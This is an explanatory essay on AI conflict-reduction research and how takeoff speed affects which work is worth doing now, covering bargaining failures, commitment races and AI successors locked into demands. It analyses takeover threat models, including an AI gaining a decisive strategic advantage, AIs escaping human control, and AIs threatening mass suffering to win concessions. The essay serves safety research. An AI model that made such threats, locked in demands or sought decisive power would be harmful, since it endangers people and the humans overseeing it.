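# Which AI conflict-reduction work to do now, under fast and slow takeoff

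## What is AI conflict-reduction work, and why does takeoff speed bear on it?

AI conflict-reduction work is research and policy aimed at preventing harmful fights, threats and failed bargains involving AI systems. These systems may act for a company, a government or a private person, or they may pursue goals that nobody meant to give them. People who do this work are mostly concerned with systems much more capable than today's that control weapons, infrastructure or a large part of an economy, because the losses from a failed bargain can grow with the power of the parties.

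The work overlaps with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their overseers want, but it aims to reduce conflict, which can arise even between AIs that faithfully serve their owners, since the owners may want different things. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why making each system safe by itself will not make a world of many systems safe. The paper uses "conflict" broadly, for any outcome between parties with partly opposed interests that could be made better for at least one of them without being made worse for anyone, including wars, lawsuits and overfished lakes.

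In this field, bargaining means any attempt to settle a dispute over anything from prices to control of territory. This broad sense goes back to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) applies it to cases ranging from algorithmic trading and litigation to diplomacy between national AI projects. AIs might also bargain over how to divide computing power, or over the values of a successor system they train together.

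### Why capable agents would fight at all

Suppose two AIs contest 100 units of computing power. Each has a 50% chance of winning all of it in a fight, but each loses 20 units by fighting, whoever wins. Each therefore expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 units from a fight, for a total of 60. A peaceful split preserves all 100 units, so both sides do better with any split that gives each between 30 and 70.

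Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, writes the general form with *d* for the value of the prize, *p* for one side's chance of winning and *c* for each side's cost of fighting. The two sides expect *pd* − *c* and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* from a fight, so the first side can take any share between *pd* − *c* and *pd* + *c* without giving either side a reason to fight. That range is 2*c* wide, or 40 units in the example. The more destructive the fight, the more deals both sides prefer to it, which is why wars between clever and well-informed parties need explaining.

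Political scientists usually approach this puzzle through James Fearon's 1995 article on rational explanations for war. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) builds on that article for artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with roughly the full range of human abilities. Clifton argues that private information, an inability to commit and incompatible demands account for practically every case in which agents that maximise expected utility reach one outcome when they would all prefer another. Conflict can also arise when one side wants to harm others and so hardly minds fighting.

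First, private information can lead to a fight. Suppose the first AI does not know how much its rival would lose by fighting. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the loss is 20 units, as before, and a 20% chance that it is only 5, in which case the rival expects 45 units from fighting and will refuse anything less. The rival would accept an offer of 45 in either case, leaving the first AI with 55. Offering 30 leaves the first AI with 70 if the rival accepts and a fight worth 30 if it refuses, for an average of 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62. The lower offer is therefore better for the first AI on average, but it has a 20% chance of causing a fight that destroys 25 units.

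A tougher rival would like to say that its costs are low, but a rival with high costs would say the same, so the claim isn't credible without proof. Providing proof can also be harmful. Clifton gives the example of an agent that would hand its opponent a decisive advantage by disclosing everything, because doing so would reveal a vulnerability. Hammond and colleagues note that this problem comes from the parties' incentives, not from a lack of skill, so general advances in AI may not remove it.

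Two sides that have all the relevant information may still fight if they can't make credible commitments. A side makes a credible commitment when it binds its future conduct in a way the other side can verify. One example is the Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, an automated arrangement meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership were incapacitated. Peaceful deals often need commitments too. Suppose both AIs know that the second is growing stronger and will soon win 95% of fights. It will then expect 75 units from fighting, so the first AI can hope to keep at most 25, which is less than the 30 it expects from fighting today. The second AI would be willing to promise the first 40 units permanently, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it is strong, so the first AI attacks while it still can. Some historians explain part of the First World War this way,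 arguing that Germany feared a Russia that could not credibly promise to stay within its bounds.

The same gap makes it hard to settle a dispute over a prize that can't be divided by drawing lots. Two countries that both want a holy site could avoid a war this way, but the loser would have no reason to give up its claim unless something bound it to honour the result.

Incompatible demands are a different failure, and better means of commitment can make them more likely. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 of the 100 units of a contested resource. Either demand alone would leave the other side 40 units, which is better than the 30 it expects from a fight. But if there is a delay before either AI can verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand, and the two demands can't both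 be met.

Finally, an AI may want its rival to do badly. If each AI in the example counts every unit its rival holds as half a unit lost to itself, the smallest peaceful share either will accept rises from 30 units to a little over 43. The range of workable deals then shrinks from 40 units to about 13. If each counts its rival's units as full units lost, both will accept only an even split, and with any more spite no deal is possible. Clifton thinks that spite strong enough to make conflict costless is unlikely. He worries about milder spite because it narrows the range of deals, so a misjudged offer or a clash of commitments more easily ends in a fight. Risk-seeking has a similar effect, since an agent that likes gambles is more willing to risk war.

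### Where takeoff speed comes in

Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond that level. A fast takeoff would last days to months, while a slow one would last years to decades. In a multipolar world, several AI systems, or the groups behind them, hold comparable power.

Takeoff speed may affect whether the world is multipolar at all. In the 2020 agenda, Clifton observes that one might expect rapid jumps in capability to favour a single dominant actor, which would have fewer rivals to fight, at least once it had secured its position. He does not treat the matter as settled, because scholars of international relations disagree about which distributions of power are safest.

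If several powers remain, the risk of conflict depends heavily on the order in which their AIs gain new abilities. Sufficiently advanced AIs might deal with private information by letting rivals inspect copies of them. They might solve commitment problems by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. An AI that cannot yet redesign itself or read another AI's workings can do neither. Clifton suggests that early in a slow, multipolar takeoff, AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can do either, and would then be little better than humans at avoiding one. Even AIs that could build a more transparent successor might choose not to, because if the work is difficult and slow, they may fall behind their rivals while doing it.

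A slow takeoff could increase the risk of conflict by prolonging the period in which AIs can do great damage but cannot yet reassure each other. It also gives people time to watch how the systems behave, fix what goes wrong and build institutions. A fast takeoff leaves little time for this, so AIs may have to go through it with the habits and commitments they had at the start. Some researchers conclude that work done in advance matters most if takeoff is fast, but the shortage of time alone is not enough to support that conclusion. Speed also affects how closely the AIs that eventually bargain over large stakes will resemble the ones we can study now.

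### What people are working on

Present work falls into five kinds, which differ in method and in how closely they depend on today's technology.

- Bargaining theory uses mathematics and philosophy to find out which ways of making demands and commitments avoid ruinous failures. One product is the safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies.
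- In tests of models, researchers put language models into negotiations, games or written dilemmas and record what they do. They separate capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do, as in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals.
- Cooperative training changes the data or the training tasks so that a model acquires helpful dispositions and does not acquire vengefulness or spite. Training that rewards a model for beating its opponents, and not for doing well in absolute terms, is one suspected source of spite, because harming an opponent then pays.
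- A model specification is a developer's written account of how its models should behave; some developers call theirs a constitution. A developer could add provisions on threats, commitments and fair dealing, and DiGiovanni points out that strong norms of impartiality in a specification open to outside audit would work as a partial commitment towards other parties.
- Institutions and protocols govern dealings between AIs from outside. Hammond and colleagues propose, among other things, unique identifiers for AI agents, on which reputation systems could rest, and limits on the kinds of commitment that people may hand over to machines.

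Each kind of work can affect several causes of conflict. For example, a protocol that lets one AI verify another's promises helps with commitment problems, and a specification that discourages hasty ultimatums makes incompatible demands less likely. Some effects may be harmful. Clifton warns that making commitments slightly more credible could embolden some actors to make more threats, even if perfect credibility and disclosure would remove both informational and commitment problems.

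### A short history

The subject took its present shape in 2020. In January the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation, published Clifton's agenda, which drew on game theory, international relations, machine learning and decision theory to help prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems. In December Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed a wider field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They named four abilities that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. The paper led to the creation of the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's page on the paper. In February 2025 the foundation published its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by 44 authors from universities,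 AI companies and non-profit groups. The report covers conflict alongside two other kinds of failure: miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal get in each other's way, and collusion, in which AIs cooperate when people do not want them to.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) meanwhile narrowed its focus. Its *Summer Update 2026* describes two research streams. The first is on safe Pareto improvements, and DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda divides this work into tests of current models, further theory, and preparation for handing some of the theory to AI research assistants. The second is experimental and studies the "personas", or characters, that language models take on.

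Much of this work is motivated by worst-case risks from advanced AI, above all the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which the Center on Long-Term Risk exists to address. Conflict could lead to such suffering through threats. An AI that wants concessions from people who care about suffering has a reason to threaten to cause it, and may carry out the threat if bargaining fails. Other researchers want to prevent conflict for different reasons. Dafoe and colleagues want humans and AI agents to find ways to improve their joint welfare, and give the examples of self-driving cars in traffic and the world's poor preparation for pandemics. Hammond and colleagues worry about AI agents that already trade on financial markets or advise military commanders. These groups can agree on much of the practical work but rank it differently. For example, preventing a failed trade that wastes half its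 value would matter to an economist but be close to irrelevant to someone concerned about threats being carried out.

People working on AI conflict reduction have limited time and money, and none of them knows how long a takeoff would last or what the systems that matter will look like. A theorem about bargaining might apply to any agent, but an AI assistant might also be able to find it in an afternoon a few years from now. Tests on this year's models may say little about their successors, the effects of training models to cooperate may not last, and institutions may need more time than a fast takeoff would allow. Some early steps could even lock in a bad way of bargaining. People therefore have to decide which work to do now, which could wait, and which might be better not done at all.

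## Does early work count most if takeoff is fast?

The best-known argument for planning around a fast takeoff dates from 2014, when Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked which takeoff speeds would be better for the world and what the answer meant for people working on AI safety. They wrote about AI safety in general rather than conflict between AIs, but most of their reasoning also applies to conflict work, with one exception.

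### The 2014 argument

Nobody knows what form AGI will take, so safety work on a specific design may not help with the one that gets built. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have years with systems much like the dangerous ones and could tailor their work to them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord guess that this could make the work several times more valuable.

A slow takeoff would probably also bring in many more people. Once the danger looked imminent, concern could spread through society until the work had at least as much support as work on climate change. The total amount of work might then be hundreds of times what people had done before. The post acknowledges that a few people working for a long time have some advantages over many people working at once, because later steps can build on earlier ones. But it argues that the extra work would probably outweigh those advantages, and a slower takeoff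 also leaves more time for work in sequence.

If takeoff is fast, a year of research done today is a noticeable share of all the work people will ever do on the problem, because there is little time for anyone to do more. The same year is a tiny part of a large and mostly better-aimed effort if takeoff is slow. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that safety researchers should generally focus on fast takeoff, as a hedge against an outcome they would rather avoid.

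Cotton-Barratt and Ord limit this advice to direct technical work. People who choose a strategy for the field may change how fast takeoff is, so they can't assume a fast one. The post's example is neuromorphic AGI, which imitates the brain. It would be hard to understand and control, so anyone certain of a fast takeoff would want to avoid it. But being hard to understand might also make it worse at rapidly improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this could be a reason to prefer it. They also worry that safety researchers who dwell on the power of self-improving AI may encourage someone to build it.

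Some conflict-reduction work, such as a proof about when making threats is advantageous, is unlikely to change the speed of AI progress. But a treaty that limits development might change it, and so might a protocol that makes companies comfortable deploying more agents. People who work on such treaties or protocols therefore can't simply assume a fast takeoff.

However, the likely number of powerful AIs is a reason not to focus conflict work on fast takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to be more multipolar, because developers would license copies of their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. This is a minor issue for safety work in general, but research on how AIs bargain with one another is of little use if there is only one powerful AI.

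### Who would do the work

Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, also compares fast and slow takeoff, focusing on who does the research in each. In a fast takeoff, the danger of AI taking over never becomes much more obvious than it is today, so people who already worry about it should expect to do most of the alignment research themselves. They can therefore pick a technical problem and try to solve it.

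In a slow takeoff, weaker systems would show many of the same problems before stronger ones did, and companies would work on them for their own reasons. Today's safety researchers would then be in a "weird collaboration across time" with a much larger group of later researchers, who might not be cautious enough. The useful work now would be guessing what that larger group will neglect. For example, Shlegeris had come to think that companies would use their current AIs to help evaluate new ones without prompting from safety researchers, though they might not take the method as far as it could go.

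It isn't obvious how much of the conflict problem companies would solve by default. If AI agents spend years buying, selling and negotiating before the stakes become very high, their makers will want to fix an agent that walks away from good deals. They have less reason to fix one that wins by making threats, because the threats benefit its owner and harm someone else. Everyday commerce also gives agents little practice in handling threats of war. A slow takeoff could therefore produce a lot of work on negotiation and very little on catastrophic threats.

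### Putting numbers on the argument

A simple formula shows which assumptions matter. For each scenario, take the following quantities:

- *p*, the probability of the scenario
- *m*, the chance that several powerful AIs exist in it and could fight
- *t*, the chance that work done now transfers to those AIs
- *R*, the total amount of relevant work that people eventually do in it, with better-aimed work counting for more

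The value of one unit of work now is the sum of *p* × *m* × *t* ÷ *R* over all scenarios.

Dividing by *R* assumes logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the total work brings the same benefit. This is reasonable when nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is. Suppose a solution takes somewhere between 1 and 10,000 units of work, with each tenfold range equally likely. Then 100 units give a 50% chance of success and 1,000 units give 75%. One more unit adds about 0.11 percentage points after 100 units of work, and about 0.011 after 1,000.

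The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| *m*, several AIs that could fight | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| *t*, work transfers | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| *R*, total work | 100 | 1,000 |
| Value of a unit now | 0.00072 | 0.000096 |

Slow takeoff is more likely here, and much more likely to contain several AIs. Work done now is more likely to transfer in a fast takeoff, assuming the AIs that matter will arrive sooner and be more like today's. Overall, a unit of work still contributes 7.5 times as much value through the fast scenario as through the slow one. This difference comes entirely from *R*. Without it, the product of the other factors is 0.072 for fast takeoff and 0.096 for slow.

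If companies in a slow takeoff neglect catastrophic threats, *R* for that part of the problem might be only 150, which would raise the slow scenario's value to 0.00064, close to the fast scenario's. The result is also sensitive to *m*. If the chance of several powerful AIs in a fast takeoff is 0.05 instead of 0.3, the fast scenario's value falls to 0.00012 and the original ratio of 7.5 shrinks to 1.25. With both changes, the slow scenario's value is more than five times the fast scenario's.

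The fast scenario's advantage also depends on the kind of work. For a theorem that holds for any agent, *t* might be 0.6 in both scenarios, which would reduce the advantage to 2.5 if the other values in the table stay the same. The case for assuming a fast takeoff is therefore stronger for work tied to current models than for abstract theory.

Returns to work may not be logarithmic. If making AIs bargain safely takes at least 500 units of work, the 101st unit in a fast takeoff achieves nothing. If 300 units are enough, a slow takeoff would solve the problem without any help from today's researchers. When a reader of the 2014 post asked about this dependence on difficulty, the reply was that it calls for only a modest adjustment, because no existing argument about the problem's difficulty looks robust. That seems right for conflict work too, where estimates of difficulty are, if anything,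 scarcer.

The formula also treats early and late work as interchangeable. This undervalues early work if bargaining positions could become permanently fixed before later researchers arrive, and overvalues it if AI assistants could soon do the same research at little cost. Such assistants would make *R* very large even in a fast takeoff.

### What if one system wins?

The strongest objection to focusing on fast takeoff is that *m* might be close to zero. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes the older picture behind this worry, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that picture, one project builds one AI, which rapidly improves itself and gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. Research on bargaining between AIs would then be useless in the scenario where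 research is scarcest.

Even a brief lead could be enough for a group to entrench its influence. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how AI could shift power between nations, argues that a group with a decisive advantage would probably use it to do so.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published separate estimates by two researchers in its note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). Both estimates are for a world in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. One researcher put the chance that some country gains a decisive advantage at 90%, and the other put it at 95% (85% for the United States and 10% for China). Using the remaining 5–10% as *m* in the formula puts the fast scenario ahead by a factor of 1.25 to 2.5. This is only a rough translation, because the estimates are about countries rather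 than AI systems and assume an early date rather than a fast takeoff.

One reply to the objection is that a fight can start before anyone dominates. A country that expects a rival to become unbeatable has a reason to attack while it still can, which is the commitment problem again. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from Perry World House, considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself, both of which come before one side has won.

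Nuclear weapons also make it hard for a leading power to dominate others safely. Rodriguez, introducing a discussion of AI and nuclear deterrence, notes that a country can't test a first strike on its actual target, so its leaders could hardly be confident that it would work. Even a 95% effective strike would be an enormous gamble. If "95% effective" means destroying 95% of the warheads, 15 would survive from an arsenal of 300. A leading power might therefore still have to bargain with a weaker one.

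This reply works better for a takeoff of many months than for one of a few days. One of Forethought's researchers notes that in a very sudden takeoff, one side might gain a decisive advantage before the other noticed a reason to go to war, while a very slow one would leave more time for treaties. The risk of war could then be highest at a speed somewhere in between. If human leaders do the bargaining in such a crisis, with AI advice, research on the behaviour of self-directed AIs will only partly apply.

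A fast takeoff could also involve several AIs from the start. Whether rivals can catch up depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start. A developer three months behind has almost no chance of catching up if takeoff lasts a week, but a reasonable chance if it lasts a year. RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate until an early lead in AGI erodes, and another in which the leader can entrench its position permanently.

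A rival could close the gap faster by theft than by imitation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if American companies soon train an AI that outperforms the best human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Two rivals might then run nearly identical systems during a fast takeoff.

A slow takeoff could also end with a single winner. Kokotajlo argued from historical cases in a 2019 essay that a gradual advance could still lead to a decisive advantage, though he called it at best one argument among many and later said it contained a big mistake. If slow takeoffs often ended with a single winner, *m* would fall in both scenarios, and the fast one would regain some of its lead in the value of early work.

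These replies make it hard to defend an *m* of zero for fast takeoff, but they don't justify returning to 0.3, at least if takeoff lasts days. With the table's other numbers, the two scenarios come out equal when *m* is 0.04, so the objection could overturn the case for fast takeoff even if it is only partly right.

### Short timelines are a different matter

A timeline is the time until advanced AI arrives, not the length of the takeoff that follows. Human-level AI could arrive next year and take two decades to far surpass people, or it could arrive in 2045 and far surpass them within a week.

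The speed and timing of takeoff both affect *R*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field does 10 units of work a year before takeoff and 200 a year during it. A takeoff that starts in two years and lasts a few days leaves a total of about 20 units. If the same takeoff starts in twenty years, the total is about 200, so a unit of work today counts for only a tenth as much. A five-year takeoff that starts in two years leaves a total of 1,020. The 2014 argument is therefore strongest if takeoff is both fast and soon.

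Takeoff will probably be somewhat slower if advanced AI arrives later, as Forethought expects. One reason is that AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or greater chip production, and the faster of these feedback loops will probably be automated first. Another is that if each improvement is difficult or expensive, AI both arrives later and advances more slowly afterward.

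Forethought's note compares leverage across scenarios in which AI research is fully automatic by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, rather than across takeoff speeds. It measures the value of preventing an AI takeover by multiplying the reduction in takeover risk by how good the future would be without a takeover. To get the second factor, it multiplies four probabilities: that nobody seizes extreme power, that no other catastrophe intervenes, that people with good enough values hold power, and that they avoid serious failures in thinking through their values or trading with people who hold different ones.

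One researcher's estimate is about 0.21 for 2027 (0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50) and 0.27 for 2035. The other's estimates are 0.044 and 0.068, respectively. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth roughly 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario. It is also worth 55–90% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 scenario.

Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.29 points, on the first researcher's numbers, or 1.54 on the second's. Forethought thinks well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start at once plausibly exceed these thresholds. Funders probably don't, because new projects take time to absorb money and resources can grow in the meantime. At the 10–25% annual growth that the note cites for the effective altruism community, eight more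 years would multiply resources by two to six.

The researchers tentatively favour the 2045 scenario for work that improves the future if no takeover happens. They consider all these estimates rough, and say they could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first on a different day.

The distinction between labour and money applies well to conflict work. A researcher who already understands bargaining theory can do conflict work this month, but a large grant can't produce many more such researchers by the end of 2027. The 30–50% and 55–90% gaps don't apply, because they measure the value of preventing an AI takeover in a calculation that already includes war and threats among the things that can spoil the future. Using them to value the prevention of war and threats would count those dangers twice. The gaps also matter less to someone whose main aim is to stop AIs from carrying out threats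 of mass suffering, since success would be worthwhile even if the future were otherwise mediocre.

Forethought's preference for 2045 applies to some conflict-reduction work. Preventing a war between states with powerful, obedient AIs would improve a future without takeover, so it does more good in scenarios where takeover is less likely. The calculation doesn't cover conflict between AIs that have already escaped human control, and the note doesn't estimate the leverage of preventing it.

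*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) recommends preparing for a wide range of AI arrival dates, because work that takes years to build up often has more leverage if AI comes late. Ord, who co-wrote the 2014 argument, gave an 80% range for AGI of 3 to 100 years, according to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*.

### How fast is AI research speeding up?

Ord published that range in March 2026, and evidence from November points towards its early end. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR conducted an investigation inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if they were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was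 responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

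A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on computing power and the easy discoveries run out. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) puts that boost at perhaps tenfold, with wide uncertainty. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project revised their forecasts largely because of METR's report. They now expect AI to make even the best human AI researchers unnecessary sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If both happen on that schedule, they would be only months apart, which would suggest a fast takeoff. However, AI that surpasses experts at office work could still be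 some way short of AI that far surpasses people at everything.

Progress is less even on tasks that call for judgement. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Weak judgement could slow takeoff if choosing what to research becomes the bottleneck. It could also delay AI help with conflict research, much of which is conceptual, so human work done now might keep its value for longer.

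Suppose all this raises the probability of a fast takeoff in the table from 0.4 to 0.7. The fast scenario's advantage then grows from 7.5 to about 26. But if *R* in a slow takeoff is only 150 and *m* in a fast one is only 0.05, the slow scenario still has the advantage, by a factor of about 1.5.

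## When could bargaining positions become fixed for good?

A lock-in is an early choice that later systems or people cannot undo. For example, if an AI binds itself and its successors to a bargaining position, even good research done afterwards can't change that position. Lock-in could therefore make conflict work urgent even in a slow takeoff, which might otherwise leave time to make up for a late start.

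In the invented numbers for slow takeoff, people eventually do 1,000 units of work. If positions become fixed after only 200 of them, the other 800 come too late. A unit of work done now is then worth five times as much, and the fast scenario's advantage shrinks from a factor of 7.5 to 1.5.

### Before and after time T

In DiGiovanni's June 2026 model of AI bargaining, two AIs, Alice and Bob, will each eventually bargain using a "program", a procedure that takes in information about the situation and the other side's program and produces demands. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if Bob refuses.

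Time T is the first moment when each AI knows which single program the other has committed to. Its timing depends on when both AIs choose a program and check the other's choice, not on an outside deadline. After T, the programs exchange their demands and their fallbacks, the actions they will take if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the AIs split the resource. If not, each follows its fallback, which could be walking away or going to war.

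Most of the important choices come before T, when each AI can do three kinds of things:

- It can commit, either to a single program or to a partial constraint, such as never accepting less than half. It can also hand its remaining choices to a successor.
- It can open or close information channels, such as a trusted server that shows whether the other side has committed.
- It can prepare, by thinking through strategies or by developing better ways to make and check commitments.

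Closing a channel can discourage the other side from committing to a high demand. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. Until she can, Bob might commit to a high demand, hoping she will see it and give in. If she visibly stops looking, his commitment can't influence her, so he has less reason to make it. The danger is that Bob may also stop looking, and both may then make commitments without seeing what the other has done.

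The model leaves out private information, promises that are only partly credible, and third parties. DiGiovanni doubts that adding the first two would change which remedies look most promising. The model also leaves out the choices of human developers, which is a bigger gap for anyone deciding what to work on now. Developers can narrow the programs an AI might choose from long before it chooses one, for example by training it to follow a particular decision theory.

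### Two demands for 60 units

Suppose Alice and Bob, the two AIs from the earlier example, each bind a successor to demand 60 of the 100 units before learning that the other has done the same. The demands total 120 units, so the successors fight. Each can expect 30 units from the fight, compared with 50 from an even split.

This can happen without either AI making a reasoning error. Suppose Alice could instead look first, accept 40 units if Bob has already committed, and split evenly if he has not. Let *q* be the chance that Bob has committed to 60. A blind commitment gives her an expected 60(1 − *q*) + 30*q*, or 60 − 30*q*. Looking first gives her 40*q* + 50(1 − *q*), or 50 − 10*q*. The blind commitment is better whenever *q* is below one half. If each AI puts the chance at 40%, each expects 48 units from committing and 46 from looking, so both commit and both end up with 30. A more destructive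 war would make them more careful, but even if war destroyed everything, committing blind would still be better whenever *q* was below 20%.

An obvious remedy is a conditional promise, in which Alice demands 60 units but accepts less if she verifies that Bob has made an incompatible commitment. But if Bob expects her to back down, he has a reason to demand more. If she would accept anything better than a fight, he can ask for almost 70. DiGiovanni notes in the research agenda that contains the original 60% example that an AI might foresee this and stick with an unconditional demand.

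*Taboo “equilibrium”* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains that looking before committing has the same weakness. If Bob looks at Alice's program before choosing his own, he probably means to adapt to it, so Alice can add a clause that demands more from anyone who looked. If she can't write such a clause, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as Bob has visited it. Suppose Bob would end up with 31 units if he looked. Demanding 60 without looking is then the better gamble for him unless he is about 97% sure that it will lead to a fight.

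Some conditional commitments may avoid the trap. For example, safe Pareto improvements can change what happens after demands clash without changing the demands themselves.

### The race to commit first

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents that look only at the consequences of their actions gain by committing before their rivals do. Such an agent will give in to a credible threat, and will make threats when it expects others to give in. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same.

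An agent commits "before" its rival if it settles its commitment before learning about the rival's, regardless of which came first in time. Thinking hard about a rival is one way to learn what it will do, so agents are under pressure to commit before they think hard about their rivals.

Kokotajlo gives the example of two AGIs that each modify themselves to punish bullies but use different formulas for a fair split. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose Alice can use all 100 units, Bob can use only 50, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for, which is about 67 for Alice and 33 for Bob. If each AI has adopted the formula that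 favours it, each sees the other as a bully. When they meet years later, they may be locked into a war that neither wanted.

Sceptics reply that an intelligent AI would foresee the danger of committing to a bargaining position too early. Kokotajlo answers that the incentive to commit operates early, when an AI may not yet be wise enough to do so. Others point out that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but this may not hold for AIs. Unlike a person, an AI might be able to bind itself for life on a whim, by changing its code. It might also care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet many other powerful agents.

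A more constructive reply is to settle on a fair demand and reject unfair ones often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose Bob considers 50 units fair and Alice demands 60. If he accepts with a probability just under two-thirds and otherwise fights, she expects slightly less than the 50 she would get by making a fair demand. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), objects that this deters Alice only if she chooses her demand in response to Bob's policy. Bob chose his policy without responding to hers, and she may do the same. If she has already locked in 60, his policy leads to a fight about a third of the time.

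"Updateless" agents follow the policy they would have chosen before learning certain facts. Such an agent could correct a commitment it made only because it overlooked a better option. But as DiGiovanni points out, two updateless agents that both refuse to let the other's demand sway them are again playing Chicken.

Another idea is to make the punishment proportionate. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence) gives an example in which two sides each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, a small loss. If both sides demand 60 units, the same rule leaves each with 20, which is worse than the 30 they expect from war. Proportionate punishment is therefore useful only if the demands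 are nearly compatible.

The post's author found a possibly fatal flaw within days. An AI might do better by yielding to any rival that had locked in its demand without foreseeing that the AI would yield. This exception would reward rivals for committing without thinking, which would restart the race to commit.

None of this makes war likely. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. The reason to worry is that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee they will avoid it, and the losses could be enormous.

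### How an early choice could bind later systems

The most direct way to fix a bargaining position for good is to build it into a successor. An AI that trains its replacement, or helps people train it, can pass on a fixed demand or a fixed response to threats. Companies do something similar when they hire a manager to keep the firm in a market rather than to maximise profit, which changes how rivals expect the firm to respond to threats. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, points out that this works only if outsiders can confirm that the incentives have changed, which may be hard if the successor is as opaque as its maker. A successor built to demand 60 units will hold out for them even if nobody believes it will, so an attempt to make a demand credible can fail and still lock the demand in.

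Adopting a fixed decision procedure could settle many bargains at once. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments in one step. Early attitudes to decision theory may also persist without anyone locking them in. DiGiovanni notes that they don't correct themselves, so later AIs may inherit them from earlier AIs or from people.

Treaties and contracts can bind later systems too, though they usually need the parties' consent. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish commitments that one party can make alone from those that require several parties, such as legal contracts. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a mechanism in which each AI agent proposes an action, and the proposals bind the agents only if all of them accept the joint plan. Under that rule, two incompatible demands for 60 units each would never take effect. The parties could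 still agree to bad terms, and an early agreement between states or firms might bind AIs that had no say in it.

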